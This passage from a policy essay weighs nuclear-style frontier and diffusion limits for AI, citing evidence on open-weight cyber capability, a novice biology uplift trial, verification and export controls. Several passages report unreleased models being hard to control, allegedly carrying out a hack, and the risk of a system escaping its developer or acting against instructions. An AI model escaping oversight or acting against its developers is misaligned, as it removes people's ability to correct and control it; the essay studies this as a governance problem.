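2. Trailing systems can cross danger thresholds of their own.
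3. The actors, their incentives and the means of checking on them differ between the two cases.
4. One set of rules will therefore handle at least one of the two dangers badly.

The argument also assumes that rules against these dangers would do more good than harm, and critics mostly attack that assumption.

### What only the leaders can do

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on the debates inside both companies. The sources say that the companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack.

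Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot test the models. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed a similar worry under his own name, three days after his company released GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.)

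These dangers can arise before a company releases anything. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. An article in Lawfare argues that government reviews focused on deployment miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use of AI. A diffusion limit would not help if a system escaped its developer's control.

The weak point is the word "only". Chinese developers have taken seven months on average to reach the American level, so they will probably be able to create most of the same dangers within a year or so. The leaders differ because they meet each danger first, when nobody has experience of it. A frontier limit would give researchers more time to learn how to control a more powerful kind of system before anyone built one.

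### What trailing models can do

The best evidence about trailing models concerns cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Across all its cyber tests, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

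NIST, the American standards agency, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these scores do not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded company. But attackers can afford many attempts. At advertised prices, AISI's longest runs cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, while the older closed models cost $85.

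A less capable model can also be more dangerous to have in circulation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best closed models in capability but far behind them in safety.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks similar to those needed to recover a virus from genetic material. Half could use AI models and half had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent range for the ratio of the first rate to the second is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found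 no benefit from AI, but its results are also consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chances.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then assemble them. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 had managed the assembly, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for assembly was as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). Part of the problem was bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

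They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit, but until someone runs it, nobody knows whether today's models can get a novice through the whole process. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern. The threshold is fixed while models improve, so trailing models will probably cross it eventually unless progress stops. They may already be close to it in cybersecurity.

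### Who would have to comply

The two nuclear tracks mostly applied to different governments, but in AI the same company can fall under both. Anthropic, for example, would have to restrict its training under a frontier limit and guard its weights under a diffusion limit. China's government would also have to agree to both limits.

The incentives differ much more clearly. A leading company that slows down loses its lead unless its rivals slow down too, so it needs assurance that they will. A company that publishes its model weights gains users and influence, and assurances about what frontier companies are doing would not change that. Terrorists and criminals will not sign an agreement, so a limit on diffusion has to apply to the people who could supply them.

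Inspectors would also have different jobs on the two tracks, because the leaders train their models at large, known sites, while a cheater below the frontier could use a small, hidden one.

### Whether different dangers need separate rules

One set of rules can sometimes address two problems. The NPT forbids newcomers from building a bomb and also requires the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts leaders and newcomers under the same cap. So the argument supports two kinds of rule, but a single treaty could contain both.

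The reasons for separating the two tracks are practical. Two or three leading states can reach a bargain without waiting for a hundred other governments, and the rules on the other track can survive if that bargain fails, just as the IAEA kept inspecting reactors after New START expired.

Two tracks may also be too few. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that AI can become more capable without any advance in the underlying model, for example through the systems developers build on top of it. A cap on training compute misses such gains, whoever makes them. The paper suggests also governing those systems, the organisations that provide them, AI agents and cloud services. Rules for organisations would fall under both tracks, because they could cover how a company uses an unreleased model and whether it publishes one.

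The two kinds of limit also depend on each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of an agreement that caps computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level in tests of AI research. As a second line of defence, the paper recommends stopping the spread of models that can already automate the restricted research. If anyone could download such a model, a small secret team could use it to carry on the work the agreement was meant to stop.

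### The four nuclear conditions applied to AI

The superpowers' two regimes rested on four conditions, and AI meets them only in part.

Nobody can take away the models that American and Chinese companies already have, because weights are easy to copy and hide. But chip suppliers can slow down work on their next models, since American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan and Chinese companies still prefer foreign ones. By the 1960s no exporter could have slowed the Soviet Union this way, because both superpowers had their own uranium and enrichment plants. American chip rules have slowed China without its consent, although they have not stopped it. A cap on both countries would still need both to agree.

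The United States and China share an interest in keeping terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. One of them, Zheng Lefeng, expects cooperation on this to be easier than on military or economic matters because neither country would have to restrict its own development. Kyle Chan proposes common limits on what models will help with, so that criminals cannot switch to models from the laxer country.

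But the United States and China both want to sell AI to other states, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons from them. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement like the NPT is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

The difference in verification is real today, but it will shrink as more countries build data centres that could train models as well as run them.

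Critics of the nuclear comparison most doubt that AI has a scarce input to control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make comparable ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption software rather than centrifuges, since both are files that anyone can distribute instantly. It still recommends controls on hardware, which people can inspect.

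Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* largely reconciles these views by distinguishing policies aimed at the frontier, where training needs ever more computing power, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which gets cheaper every year. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of companies able to build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

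The scarcity of bomb material mainly held back newcomers. Controlling chips can help enforce a limit on frontier AI, but it is a poor way to keep newcomers from gaining a capability that the leaders have had for two years.

### No line between civilian and military AI

Klyman and Piliero object to copying nuclear rules mainly because the same AI system can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. The AI Frontiers essay adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's strategic value, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance.

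A cap on training compute doesn't need a line between civilian and military uses, because it applies to large training runs whatever their purpose. But it stops useful work along with dangerous work, so it sacrifices much more than a ban on bomb-grade uranium does. The argument that AI's value grows gradually applies to the balance of power between states but is less convincing for misuse, where danger begins at an absolute level of capability. The AI Frontiers essay also acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

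Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what governments do with AI than what they build. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from having the ability to carry out such attacks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required the American and Soviet navies to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice of large training runs.

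Such agreements are easier to reach than caps. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes agreements on AI in the nuclear field as particularly promising and notes that cooperation there has already made modest progress. But a government's promise about its own conduct does not restrain a terrorist or a model that acts against its developer's instructions.

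### What the nuclear comparison is good for

The critics make a strong case that nuclear institutions are a poor template for AI. Hatz's review of 43 works shows that scholars also use the comparison for other purposes, and it can serve some of them even where the two technologies differ.

One way to use the nuclear precedent is to borrow its concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined ideas about nuclear arms races and patent races. They found that investment in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. The distinction between a frontier limit and a diffusion limit also comes from nuclear policy, and it remains useful even though inspectors can't weigh a model as they weigh plutonium.

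Nuclear history is also a reason not to rely on a diffusion limit to protect a long pause at the frontier. Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He concluded that an AI developer should not postpone safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind even if the developer's security matched that of Los Alamos.

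In 1946, governments seriously considered very ambitious plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the shock of the atomic bomb made such proposals politically possible for a few years. That may encourage people who want an equally ambitious AI treaty, though all the plans of that period failed.

Hatz's favourable view of the comparison deserves somewhat less weight because the review covered only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and scholars who think the comparison useless seldom write such works. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can test which of its lessons would hold again.

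### Delay and defence

Toner accepts that terrorists could use advanced AI to cause catastrophic harm but thinks trying to keep the technology from them indefinitely would fail. Controls would have to become more and more invasive as the computing power required fell. An AI capability that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

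Toner calls the time between those two points an adaptation buffer. During it, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, invest in vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread to a given extent.

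They add that development and spread become harder to control as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer with a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance per year of publishing it or having it stolen. With three such developers, the chance of at least one release or theft in a year is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. The chance rises to 40 percent with ten developers and 79 percent with thirty.

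The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think nonproliferation could achieve a delay of a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps researchers' movements between countries. They recall that the United States once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. The government later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

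Kapoor and Narayanan also have a precedent for their alternative. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. Adapting was painful, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that fifteen-year-olds could once bring down major websites.

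Whether a few months are worth having depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining weak systems every three months, as a good software company might, or every two years, as a hospital or a power grid might. The share still exposed when a capability spreads is:

share exposed = 0.5^(delay ÷ time to repair half)

| Delay | Half repaired every 3 months | Half repaired every 2 years |
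|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 89% |
| 7 months | 20% | 82% |
| 10 months | 10% | 75% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 50% |

Another three months of delay halves the exposure of the fast defenders but hardly helps the slow ones. If nobody repairs anything, delay only postpones the harm. A temporary diffusion limit and defensive work therefore achieve more together than either does alone. Toner supports limited, targeted delay for this reason, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some pre-release tests could give defenders more time.

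Their case against a permanent diffusion limit is strong, but it does not settle whether the frontier should be limited. Toner says explicitly that the argument does not cover policies aimed at the frontier or the risk of losing control of AI, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have so far done little about resilience, because it requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies.

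### Private companies and excluded states

Governments own and guard nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that private companies play a much larger part in AI, and that the US government hesitates to regulate them for fear of weakening the American lead. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

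This makes a treaty harder to carry out but not impossible. Governments already use export laws to make companies follow the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, and an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw a model for all users. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero think an AI agreement could do the same. Expertise is a harder problem, because many nuclear scientists worked on government programmes, whereas AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests, as McNamara notes. Officials would therefore depend on the companies they were checking, especially under a frontier limit, which requires them to understand unreleased systems.

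States outside an agreement would object that its members were protecting their lead. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian warns that rules focused on restriction could raise barriers for poorer countries and widen the technological gap. Zheng supports keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists but opposes comprehensive denial of technology.

Most states joined the NPT despite a similar complaint because they did not want a bomb and gained from a neighbour's promise not to build one. Those reasons are much weaker for AI, which nearly every country wants for its economy. The excluded countries could also use models from outside the club. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so a club without China could not stop their spread.

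A diffusion limit would be easier to defend if it covered only a few dangerous skills. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* proposes to secure only a narrow slice of biological knowledge, such as how to turn an organism into a weapon. Other countries could then use AI for medicine and industry. They might still have some reason to suspect that the limit is a pretext, because American chip controls serve both to reduce danger and to preserve America's lead.

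### When each alternative would be the best choice

A frontier limit alone would be best if the worst dangers came from models more capable than today's, and followers could build those models only by copying the leaders. If nobody trained a dangerous model, there would be nothing to steal, distil or publish. A frontier limit alone would also be the natural choice if loss of control were the main danger and misuse a minor one. It would fail if trailing models were already dangerous. SecureBio makes this point about safeguards, which are strongest on a few closed models but provide little practical security if people can get the same answers from capable open-weight models.

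A diffusion limit alone would be best if the leaders could reliably control their systems, other people could trust them with the power, and dangerous skills needed so much computing that suppliers could keep them scarce for years. Some people in the debate Mills describes would keep the strongest models inside the companies, which would offer products based on them. This would make misuse and copying harder, but the companies could still race one another with models that their own staff have struggled to control. A diffusion limit is also vulnerable to the publication of models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce this risk only at the right points in the supply chain.

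The same rule for everyone would be best if followers caught up within weeks, because any list of leaders would be out of date almost as soon as it was written. It would also work well if dangerous systems needed far more computing than ordinary ones, because one cap could then stop the dangerous systems without restricting the rest. An equal rule also answers the charge that the leaders are protecting their own position. However, the cap has to be low enough to cover the dangerous system that needs the least computing. Leaders would then have to give up work they consider safe, and they would be likely to refuse. If negotiators raised the cap to win them over, it would miss less advanced models that are still dangerous.

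Resilience without either limit would be best if defenders could repair weaknesses faster than capabilities spread, if societies could recover from the attacks that succeeded, and if AI systems stayed under their developers' control. Ordinary cybercrime comes closest to meeting these conditions. An engineered pandemic does not meet them, because the damage would be largely irreversible and preparing new vaccines and factories takes years. The reports of uncontrollable models inside leading companies also weaken the case for this option, though they would matter less if researchers found a reliable way to control such models.

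Two tracks would be worth the extra negotiation if both dangers were serious, if the leaders would hold back only as part of a bargain with one another, and if followers stayed far enough behind for a delay to be useful. The current lag of several months is long enough only where defenders can act within that time. The case for a frontier limit is therefore stronger than that for a broad diffusion limit, and a narrow, temporary diffusion limit is easier to justify than a permanent one. If a new trial showed that open-weight models could already guide novices through every step of making a virus, restricting the next release would be too late to keep that skill from spreading, and governments would have to rely on screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines quickly.
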